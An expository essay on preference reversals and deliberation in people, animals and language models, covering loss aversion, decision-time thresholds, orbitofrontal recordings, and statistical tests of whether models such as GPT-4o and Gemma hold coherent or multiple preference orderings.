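Someone who has ranked two flats should keep to that ranking when an agent shows her a third. *The neurodynamics of choice, value-based decisions, and preference reversal* (Usher, Elhalal and McClelland, 2008) describes three ways people depart from this. Suppose she likes a cheap, small flat and an expensive, large one equally.

- In the *similarity effect*, a second cheap, small flat of about the same quality makes the large one more likely to come out ahead of the first.
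- In the *attraction effect*, a flat that is slightly smaller and slightly dearer than the cheap one makes her favour the cheap one.
- In the *compromise effect*, a flat in between becomes more popular when both extremes are available than when she compares it with only one of them.

In the example of the employee's insurance plans, decision field theory produced the similarity effect by shifting attention, and the attraction effect by letting similar options compete more strongly. Usher and colleagues prefer to explain the attraction and compromise effects by loss aversion, in which a disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size. Suppose that disadvantages count double, and that the cheap flat scores 5 for price and 1 for size, the large one 1 and 5, and the middle one 3 and 3. The flats in any pair then come out equal. When all three are available, each extreme flat's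 advantages over the other two add up to 6 and its disadvantages to 12, for a total of −6. The middle flat's advantages add up to 4 and its disadvantages to 8, for a total of −4, so it wins.

The same arithmetic produces the attraction effect. If a flat that scores 4 for price and 0 for size replaces the middle one, the cheap flat beats it on both and totals −2, while the large flat, which is worse than the new one on price, totals −5. *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010) simulated both theories and found that the version with loss aversion accounts for the effects more robustly. These simulations are evidence of how flexible the models are, but they don't test whether people compare flats in this way.

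Loss aversion also predicts that people will favour whatever they already have. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Usher and colleagues describe, people choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar split almost equally. Among those who were given one of the two and could exchange it for the other, 90 per cent kept what they had, whichever it was. A general reluctance to trade would produce the same result. The economist John List later found that experienced traders of collectables exchange such gifts much more readily than beginners.

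The attraction effect is often hard to reproduce. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found it when they described options with numbers, but usually not when people saw pictures of the options or tried them. The same year, Yang and Lynn made many attempts to produce it, and only a small minority succeeded. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people notice that one option is plainly worse than another and don't already have a strong preference. If they are right, people choosing a flat should often show the effect when they compare prices and sizes in a table, but rarely when they visit the flats.

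### Hurry, hunger and distraction

Time pressure alone can change which option most people favour. In 1987, Ola Svenson and Anne Edland reported that people choosing between student flats preferred different ones when they had to hurry. Adele Diederich later applied her attention-switching model to choices made under different deadlines. A convincing experiment has to show that the majority changes sides, because haste can also make people careless, and carelessness alone cannot reverse a majority. The evidence is stronger if the researcher has measured beforehand which attribute people consider first.

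Hunger changes the motive itself. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or unhealthy snack for delivery a week later. They asked some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and scheduled each delivery for one of those same two times of day. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
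|---|---|---|
| Asked when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Asked after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The difference between the columns is reasonable, since a chocolate bar is worth more to someone who is hungry when she gets it. The difference between the rows is harder to defend, because how hungry she is today doesn't affect how much she will enjoy a snack next week. People seem to project their present hunger onto their later selves.

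When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let the workers change their minds, and many who had ordered something healthy switched to something unhealthy. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern. The workers may also have learned something in the meantime, but new information should have led people to switch in both directions. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found a similar change on a larger scale in two home grocery delivery programmes (*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, 2020). About half of the customers accepted an offer to bind themselves to their earlier order. Those who changed their orders most were less likely to accept, which suggests that the people who most needed a commitment were the least aware of that need.

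In Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin's *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999), students memorised a number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room to recite it. Of those remembering a seven-digit number, 63 per cent chose the cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering a two-digit number. Shiv and Fedorikhin concluded that the longer number left students less capacity to think about the consequences of eating cake, so their immediate desire for it prevailed. The difference disappeared when students saw photographs of the food instead of the food itself.

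If distraction had merely made students choose at random, it could not have raised the figure from 41 per cent to above 50. But each student chose only once, so the experiment shows that the groups differed, not that any individual reversed their preference. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested a related claim, that exerting self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, and found almost no effect. This does not refute Shiv and Fedorikhin's result, because that claim concerns tiredness after a task, whereas their students had to remember the number while they chose. But it does suggest that a single experiment with a few hundred students or fewer is weak support for a general theory of temptation.

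### From small bets to large decisions

These experiments are consistent with people having stable motives. The student who kept pricing the long shot too high chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at exactly 400 each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict the direction of the reversals beforehand because people responded to chances and prizes in regular ways, but gave them different weights when choosing than when pricing. An observer who records only choices, or only prices, might therefore find a person consistent and still be quite wrong about how she will respond to the other kind of question.

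These experiments are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen in ordinary life. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the expected values of their bets. Tversky picked out the participants who seemed most likely to choose in circles, because he wanted to know whether anyone would do so reliably, and he did not claim to measure how common this is. The stakes were also low. Nobody in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment could win more than $8, and the best and worst of Tversky's gambles differed in expected value by 37 cents. A quick rule that occasionally costs a few cents may be worth using if it saves effort, which is partly why Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call their participants irrational.

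People deciding about a house or a career may think for longer, ask for advice and notice that they have contradicted themselves, as nine of the eleven students did under questioning. But a person selling her house also has to name a price, and may start from the most she could hope to get. The casino customers were used to betting and still reversed their preferences, so neither real money nor familiarity reliably prevents reversals. Repetition with feedback seems to help more, but most people rarely sell a house or choose a career, and they rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

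## What decision times and brain recordings show

The woman by the pool wavers visibly, stepping towards the water and back. Laboratory rats do much the same when food and danger lie at the same end of an alley. In 1944 the American psychologist Neal Miller explained this by assuming that a rat's tendencies to approach and to avoid a goal both strengthen as the rat gets nearer, but that avoidance strengthens faster.

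Judson Brown, who worked with Miller, tested the assumption by putting rats in harnesses and measuring how hard they pulled. Hungry rats pulled towards food with an average force of about 56 grams from 30 centimetres away and 41 grams from 170 centimetres. Rats that had received an electric shock at the end of the alley pulled away from it with 198 grams at the nearer point, but only 2 grams at the farther one. If each force changes at a constant rate with distance, the two balance about 140 centimetres from the goal. A rat that has met both food and shock at the goal should run forward from farther away, retreat if it gets closer, and end up hovering around that point.

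A rat between two places where it has been shocked also wavers, whereas a rat between two foods soon picks one. Busemeyer and Townsend built this difference into decision field theory, which therefore predicts that choices between two bad options take longer than choices between two good ones.

### Slow decisions and postponed ones

Researchers need a sign of conflict other than position in an alley to study choices such as a patient's between an operation and a course of drugs. In *Decision Making under Conflict* (2003), Diederich proposed using decision time to measure how strong a conflict is. This works best when the same person makes similar choices with similar stakes, because a higher threshold for deciding also slows her down.

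A quick decision is not always an easy one. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) analyses a model in which people decide quickly when a problem is very simple and also when it is so hard that more thought would not be worth the effort. They take longest over moderately difficult problems. Repeating the question helps distinguish the two kinds of quick decision, because someone who finds a choice easy will usually choose the same option again, while someone who has given up will choose almost at random.

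People can also escape a conflict by putting off the decision. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. Some read only about a popular Sony for $99, well below its usual price. Others read about the Sony and a second player, which was either a top-quality Aiwa for $169, also well below its usual price, or an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

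| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and top-quality Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding an attractive player made people more likely to buy nothing. If buying nothing counts as an option, this violates regularity, so a random utility model cannot explain it. Adding an unattractive player had the opposite effect, presumably because it gave people a reason to buy the Sony.

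The second row has a more ordinary explanation. Two bargains in one shop suggest that bargains are common, which is a good reason to keep looking. This objection applies less to another of Tversky and Shafir's problems, in which students first read through a list of flats and so already knew the market. They then considered two of the flats and could either take one or keep searching, at some risk of losing both. When one flat was cheaper and the other nearer to campus, 64 per cent kept searching, compared with 40 per cent when one was plainly better. These choices were imaginary, but they suggest that conflict itself makes people postpone a decision.

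Decision times are harder to interpret when people can postpone a choice. A shopper who says after two seconds that she will think about it has a short recorded decision time, although she may be torn between the players for another week.

### Recordings of alternating options

Hesitation shows that an animal is in conflict, but not whether it considers its options in turn. Researchers can look for this alternation by recording from many nerve cells at once. They have to examine each trial separately, because the switches between options happen at different times in each trial and averaging hides them.

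Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps animals evaluate rewards. Two macaques learned that pictures stood for rewards of four different values. The researchers used trials with only one picture to train a classifier, a statistical program, to recognise the pattern of activity that went with each value. They then applied the classifier from moment to moment while the monkey chose between two pictures.

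The activity alternated between the patterns for the two pictures on offer. The monkey chose more slowly when the activity switched more often. Individual cells changed their activity as the network moved from one picture to the other, so the alternation was not just between two separate groups of cells. In 2022 Balewski, Knudsen and Wallis again found that the orbitofrontal cortex represented each option in turn. The caudate nucleus, deeper in the brain, produced an early signal that predicted the choice and matched the monkeys' first eye movements.

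A classifier's output can alternate even when the brain activity doesn't. If the cells steadily represented a blend of the two values, and noise alone determined the classifier's output at each of 25 successive readings, the output would switch about 12 times. States that persist over several readings are therefore better evidence of alternation than a high number of switches. Longer trials also leave more time for switching, so the raw number of switches would rise with decision time even if switching didn't slow decisions.

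Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found patterns for value and for choice that stayed the same over time while macaques weighed costs against benefits. This is compatible with alternation, because a network can represent value in the same way throughout a decision while the option it evaluates keeps changing.

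The alternation may partly follow the eyes. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), researchers showed two macaques two risky offers, one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, with a blank delay after each. During the delays, the monkeys looked at the empty places where the offers had been. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected the value of the offer that had appeared where the monkey was looking, even if it was not the most recent one. The longer a monkey looked at a place, the more likely it was to choose the offer that had appeared there. Fluctuations in the activity also correlated with the coming choice.

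These results fit the idea that attention shifts during deliberation and that these shifts affect the choice. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism in decision field theory, where attention moves between attributes such as cost and quality, because the monkeys' brain activity switched between options. When a picture stands for a single reward, there are no separate attributes to switch between, so an experiment on competing motives would need options that are good in different ways.

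### Rats at a junction

Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes pause and turn their heads one way and then the other. Psychologists have called this "vicarious trial and error" since the 1930s, on the theory that the rat tries out each path in its mind. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found evidence for that theory in recordings from the hippocampus, where many cells are normally active only when the rat is in a particular place. As a rat paused at the junction, cells for places further along the maze became active, first along one branch and then along the other.

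Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, found that reward signals in the orbitofrontal cortex rose immediately after each reorientation. They concluded that the rat commits to a direction and then represents the reward it expects there. If so, the signal comes too late to have caused the turn, although a disappointing expectation might still make the rat turn back. When the rat reached a site and found no food, the activity switched to representing the site where food would have been.

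Alternation in the hippocampus does not always mean that an animal is changing its mind. Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in rats approaching a fork, hippocampal activity could switch between representing one path and the other about eight times a second, even as the rats were running. This cycling may keep both possibilities available whether or not the rat is in doubt.

More recent work on rats mostly concerns the roles of different brain regions in a choice. *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (2025) reports that a rat's strategy, such as repeating a rewarded response, predicted how accurately a classifier could read its choices from the orbitofrontal cortex, but not from the secondary motor cortex. In studies of deliberation, the signal may therefore be hard to read in some animals merely because they use a different strategy.

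### From decoding to causes

A classifier can show that a pattern of activity accompanies an option, and sometimes that it appears before the choice, but neither finding shows that the pattern affects the choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that activity related to the choice appeared in rats' orbitofrontal cortex before it appeared in the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. We would expect that order if the orbitofrontal cortex drives the striatum, but a third region could also drive both and reach the orbitofrontal cortex first.

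To show that neural activity causes choices, researchers have to change that activity. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues did this in monkeys with electrical stimulation, as reported in Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*. A weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value the monkey placed on individual offers and shifted its choices predictably. A strong current disrupted the comparison and made the choices more variable. Many studies in people, cited in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), also link damage or dysfunction in this region to abnormal decisions.

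The region therefore seems to influence which option an animal chooses. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, one of Ballesta's co-authors, thinks the same circuit probably helps people choose a career or a spouse, but the experiments tested only monkeys choosing between drinks. The stimulation experiments also don't show whether switching prolongs a decision, because hard choices could cause both the switching and the delay. A better test would detect a switch as it begins, block it on randomly chosen trials, and see whether the animal then decides sooner.

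### When long indecision is a reason to stop

Recordings also give some support to the idea of a threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Michael Shadlen's experiments on monkeys that watched flickering dots and judged which way some of them moved. Activity in cells that control eye movements rose faster when more dots moved together, and reached the same level just before each decision. This suggests a constant threshold, but would also fit a falling one. If growing urgency amplifies the evidence, the amplified signal can reach the same level each time even though the animal needs less evidence the longer it deliberates.

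Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, ask what a rational agent would do. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. Her thoughts give her noisy evidence of how much she would like each one, and each unit of time she spends deciding makes her worse off by the same amount. Suppose first that she knows how much better one flat is than the other, but not which one is better. If the evidence is still even after a long time, that is just bad luck. She is back where she started, so her threshold for how much evidence she needs before choosing should stay the same.

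Usually she would not know how far apart the flats are. Long indecision then tells her something, because clearly different flats would probably have produced a clear lead by now. The flats are likely to be close, so a mistake would cost her little. She also learns more slowly as time passes, because each new thought adds less to what she already has. For both reasons, she should settle for a smaller lead. For long deliberations, her best threshold is approximately

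1 / [2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)],

where c is the cost per unit of time, σ₀ is her initial uncertainty about how much she would like each flat, α is the noise in her evidence and t is the time she has spent. The table takes σ₀ and α as 1 and c as 0.1.

| Time spent | Expected gap between the flats if the evidence is even | Lead she needs to stop | Chance that she picks the better flat if she stops now and the true gap is 1 |
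|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56% |

If the evidence is still even after 19 units, learning for certain which flat is better would gain her only about 0.13 on average over picking one at random. That gain is worth at most 1.3 units of her time.

The last column implies that if she stopped after 19 units on two separate occasions, she would choose differently about half the time, even though her utilities had not changed. Such a preference reversal is not a sign of incoherence, and it will rarely leave her much worse off, because flats that take so long to choose between are usually close in utility.

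The theory also explains why people take longer to choose a flat than to choose lunch, even when the options differ by the same amount. They start out more uncertain about flats, so they have more to learn. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring that uncertainty beforehand and using it to predict how long people will take. Decision field theory's explanation, which relies on high thresholds, lacks an independent check of this kind.

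### Do people's thresholds fall?

More time makes for better choices when someone else sets the deadline, but when a person decides for herself when to stop, her slow choices should be worse than her quick ones if her threshold falls. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, notes that slower choices in experiments are usually less accurate than quick ones, but are more accurate when participants are rewarded for speed.

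Slow mistakes alone are weak evidence that thresholds fall. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a constant threshold can also produce them when researchers pool choices of varying difficulty. Easy choices finish early and are mostly right, so the slow choices are mostly hard ones, where mistakes are more common.

They therefore fitted their model to individuals, using data from an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. The 39 participants went without food for three hours, rated 70 foods from −10 to +10, and then made about a hundred choices between pairs of them. Afterwards they had to eat the food they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. Allowing the threshold to fall improved the fit significantly for all but three people. The approximately optimal shape fitted 30 of the 39 better than an exponential decline.

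The direct comparison of times gave weaker evidence. Only 12 people were significantly quicker when they chose the food they had rated higher, and seven were slightly slower. Most people rarely chose the lower-rated food, so the comparison may have had too little data. The fits also assume that the difference between two ratings equals the difference in utility, which is a strong assumption for ratings on a scale from −10 to +10.

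Bhui later avoided that problem by paying people according to how many dots moved in the direction they chose, so he knew exactly how much the options differed. Quicker decisions were again more accurate, and a falling threshold fitted the data better than a constant one. Other results are mixed. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) found that most participants in a task about detecting a canoe's movement lowered their thresholds, but not along the optimal curve. It also cites work by Hawkins and colleagues in which constant thresholds described most participants better. People in those tasks may have decided too fast for their thresholds to fall.

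A falling threshold would not prove that people are rational, either. Fudenberg and colleagues show that every threshold is optimal for some value of time, if that value may change freely during the decision. A researcher therefore has to know what people's time is worth to test whether they deliberate for the right length of time.

### Deliberating for too long

People spend more time on closer choices. In *The allocation of time in decision-making* (2009), Chabris, Laibson and colleagues asked people to make 27 choices between rewards at different times. A model in which people take longer when the options are closer in value explained 54 per cent of the variation in average decision time. On its own, this result is compatible with good use of time. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) argue that such findings can be reconciled with rational decision-making, even though spending time on choices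 that hardly matter may seem wasteful. One reason is that a person may not know how little a choice matters until she has thought about it.

The evidence in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (2016), by Oud and colleagues, is harder to explain in this way. The researchers rewarded people for giving more time to the choices where picking the better option gained them the most, but people did not respond to these incentives and spent too long on choices between options of nearly equal value. People allocated their time better when the researchers cut them off for taking too long.

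The important result is that people earned more with the cut-off. A person who was already using her time as well as possible could not gain from a limit, because she could have stopped at the same moments without one. She might also have cared about getting each answer right, in which case the limit would have taken away something she valued that the experimenters did not measure. But she would still have earned less by deliberating longer.

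One plausible explanation is that people take a tie as a sign that they need to think more, and feel this more strongly the longer it lasts, even though the tie suggests that either option would do. It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* notes that researchers know little about whether people adapt their thresholds to the value of their time. A woman who has spent three weeks comparing two flats on paper would probably do well to set herself a deadline. But if she has yet to visit either of them in the evening, when the bar downstairs is open, she has a good reason to wait, because the tie so far is much weaker evidence that either would do.

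## Choice tests on language models

A language model is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Researchers can ask a model to choose between the same pairs of options repeatedly, as Tversky asked his students. If they start a new session for each question, the model has no record of its earlier answers. It may not always answer the same question the same way, because chance usually plays some part in which token comes next. Researchers say that a model "prefers" the option it tends to choose. This use of the word doesn't assume that the model wants anything, or that it doesn't.

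In the usual test, a researcher describes two options and tells the model to choose "A" or "B". She repeats the question many times, swapping the order of the options and sometimes changing the wording. After doing this for many pairs, she gives the options scores that predict the answers as well as possible. She also counts how many sets of three options are circular, meaning that the model chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, or the reverse. If the model answered at random, a quarter of the sets would be circular on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are circular.

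### One noisy utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they used only about 9,000, the ones they expected to learn most from. They asked about each of these pairs 20 times, ten times in each order.

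They then fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model that gives each outcome its own average utility and its own amount of noise. The chance that the language model chooses x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of its noise, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability. Suppose that the parrot has an average utility of 1 and noise of 0.6, and a coffee mug has an average of 0 and noise of 0.8. The ratio is then 1, and the model chooses the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

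The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's more frequent choice in 92.0 per cent of the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (the correlation was about 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). More capable models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes.

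Swapping the order of the options keeps *position bias*, a tendency to pick the first or the last option, from being mistaken for a preference. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome 10 times out of 20, so it looks indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete, but part of the increase could be a decline in position bias.

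### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and then answered the one it chose. In another, it chose between two professional tasks and began work. The researchers cut this work off after 300 tokens, without telling the model beforehand.

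The models often made similar choices. They tended to choose explaining a concept over making ethical judgments or recommending products, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, most models picked the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors.

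On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to make fewer circular choices. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest position bias, it was −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be chance with only 14 models. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 models without strong position bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

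Position bias can affect the cycle counts because the researchers randomised the order of the options and did not correct for the bias. If a model always picks the first option and sees each pair once, the random order determines its answers, so about a quarter of its triples will be circular. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the professional tasks, where its odds of choosing the first of two otherwise equal tasks were 257 to 1. Models that could reason before answering had much less bias. With their average bias, they would choose the favoured position between equal tasks about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the other models.

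Wang and colleagues give more weight to the results for all 20 models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the question is whether someone can rely on a model's choices, since a dealer who controls the order of the options could lead a strongly biased model through almost any series of swaps. But to judge whether more capable models rank the tasks themselves more consistently, it is better to exclude position bias. With that bias excluded, the evidence that they do is moderate for the Quora questions and weak for the professional tasks.

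### Preferences in the token scores

Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every possible token. Researchers can read these scores directly if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open-weight models and estimated the probabilities for five proprietary ones. They asked each model to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and to reply with a single token, without reasoning first.

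The chance of each token is proportional to

exp(score / τ),

where τ is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. This is the same as adding independent noise of a particular kind to each score and choosing the highest total, so the model's choice of token is exactly a random utility model. It follows that the model cannot rank the possible answers to a single question in a circle. Its choices can be inconsistent only because another question, or another wording, leads it to compute other scores.

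To correct for position bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of answering "A" is 3 when A is a bond and B is a share, and 1 when they change places. Half the difference, 1, measures the preference for the bond, and half the sum, 2, measures the bias toward the first position. The corrected figures show a preference for the bond, although the model usually picks whichever investment comes first.

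They then scored the models on six axioms, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Axiom | What a score of 1 means | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always gives one of the permitted answers | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to choose either of two identical investments | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
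| Continuity | As one investment gradually becomes better than another, its preference passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Its preferences between pairs never form a circle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A third investment, worse than both others, leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

"Completeness" means less here than in decision theory, since a model could score 1 while answering at random. Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score. Most models did badly on reflexivity. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave almost all the probability to one of two identical investments. It also had the lowest score for independence, 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15 when the inferior investment appeared.

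Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of investments is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, so the instability shows only when two options are nearly equal. The high transitivity scores support this, but they measure preferences after correction for position, whereas someone who asks a model once which investment to buy gets an uncorrected answer.

### Several orderings in one model

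Like Tversky, Mazeika and colleagues treat departures from a model's usual choice as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) object, as Regenwetter and colleagues did to Tversky, that the answers may come from several rankings, each transitive. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people answered similar questions. The researchers presented each of the 1,225 pairs in a set in four wordings and both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

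The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with noise could have produced the answers. If every option has a fixed score and independent noise of the same kind, the answers must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, apart from sampling error. The researchers measured how far each triple violated this rule. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which the chance of choosing one option over another depended only on how often each won overall. In nearly all cases, the real answers violated the rule by more than sampling error could explain. This remained true when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so neither position bias nor a mixture of wordings can fully explain the violations.

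For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The shortfalls varied greatly. For a fixed wording and order, OLMo 3 7B typically fell short by 9 percentage points more than expected on the moral choices. Qwen 3.6 35B fell short by only 0.02 points more than expected on city populations, a difference that is statistically significant but hardly matters.

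Chawla and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their test rules out every random utility model, including the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. The fitted model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. This makes some pairs noisier too, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as it did with the insurance plans. But unequal noise cannot explain GPT-OSS's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in the fitted model the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

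### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each question, the language model in effect draws one ordering at random. It then either tosses a fair coin or chooses according to the scores in that ordering. The chance that it chooses option i over option j is the sum, over all the orderings k, of

πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

Here πₖ is the weight of ordering k, αₖ is the chance of a coin toss, and θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ordering.

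To describe how widely the weight is spread, the researchers calculate an *effective number of orderings*,

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

The effective number of orderings is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine questions gave weights of about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, for an effective number of roughly 2.6. The models' figures follow, with asterisks where the fit did not converge properly.

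| Model | Moral choices | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Eight of the 28 figures are 1.0, and in all eight cases the answers still failed the test for a single ordering. Something other than a mixture must explain those failures. One possibility is unequal noise. Another is that the model compares options on several dimensions, like the employer in Tversky's theory who squares differences in intelligence. Figures near 5 are also hard to interpret, because 5 was the maximum and the procedure was less reliable at that value in simulations.

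A model with more orderings will always fit the data better, so the researchers tested its predictions on pairs they had left out. It predicted these better than a single ordering did for moral choices and half-lives, but little or no better for jokes and populations. Yet the effective number of orderings for jokes and populations was above 1.5 in nine of 14 cases. The extra orderings may describe quirks of the pairs the researchers used to fit them.

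Some of the orderings on the moral choices are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, in which it spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, much like the most common ordering among people. In the second most common human ordering, people spare doctors and executives instead. On factual questions, an extra ordering looks more like a persistent mistake. Denver was the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Finding several orderings in a model therefore doesn't show that it has several sets of values.

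Chawla and colleagues call this picture a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on the writing of people who disagree. But they claim only that a model behaves *as if* it had several orderings, and make no claim about what happens inside it. When a model answers without reasoning first, it computes the probability of each answer directly from the question, which need not involve switching between orderings. When it reasons first, its reasoning may differ each time and could favour different orderings. One way to look for real switching would be to ask for several choices in one reply. If the model had adopted the ordering that protects children, its other choices in that reply should follow it too.

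### How coherence can rise while a pattern remains

The evidence that capable models are coherent is compatible with the evidence that they have several preference orderings. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C on 60 per cent of occasions and B, C, A on the other 40 per cent. It chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60 per cent of the time. Its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, so a researcher who counts cycles among them finds none, and a single utility function predicts them all. But the choices badly violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses B over C, and so every time.

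A model that becomes more consistent as it becomes more capable may only be giving more weight to one ordering of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o made its more frequent choice 90.3 per cent of the time on average. A measure of accuracy that counts only majority choices cannot show whether the other answers, about one in ten, followed a pattern of their own.

A low overall rate of circular choices can also hide a high rate among the choices involving one option. Fifty cities make 19,600 triples, so a 1 per cent rate means 196 circular triples. If all 196 included Denver, one in six of the triples containing Denver would be circular, even though the model ranked the other 49 cities consistently.

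Results from Chawla and colleagues offer some support for this account. For a fixed wording and order, Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess shortfall than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, but it still failed the test for a single ordering on all four. Its effective number of orderings was lower than Gemma 3 12B's on the moral choices but higher on the jokes. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that one model can be less inconsistent overall than another and still need more orderings to describe its choices.

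### Does the question create the preference?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will produce a preference even if it had none before. Good controls for order and wording do not remove this problem, and a high coherence score does not rule it out. Suppose a man must say which town he prefers in every pair drawn from a hundred unfamiliar towns. If he always names the one that comes first alphabetically, his answers will be complete and transitive, and a utility function will predict them perfectly, but they will not show where he would like to live.

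The comparison with random answers therefore shows only that a model follows some stable rule. To find out whether the rule reflects a preference, researchers can let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test on moral dilemmas in which a model can choose one of two actions or answer "Equal" or "Depends". The test leaves those last two answers out of the ranking and reports separately how often a model gives them.

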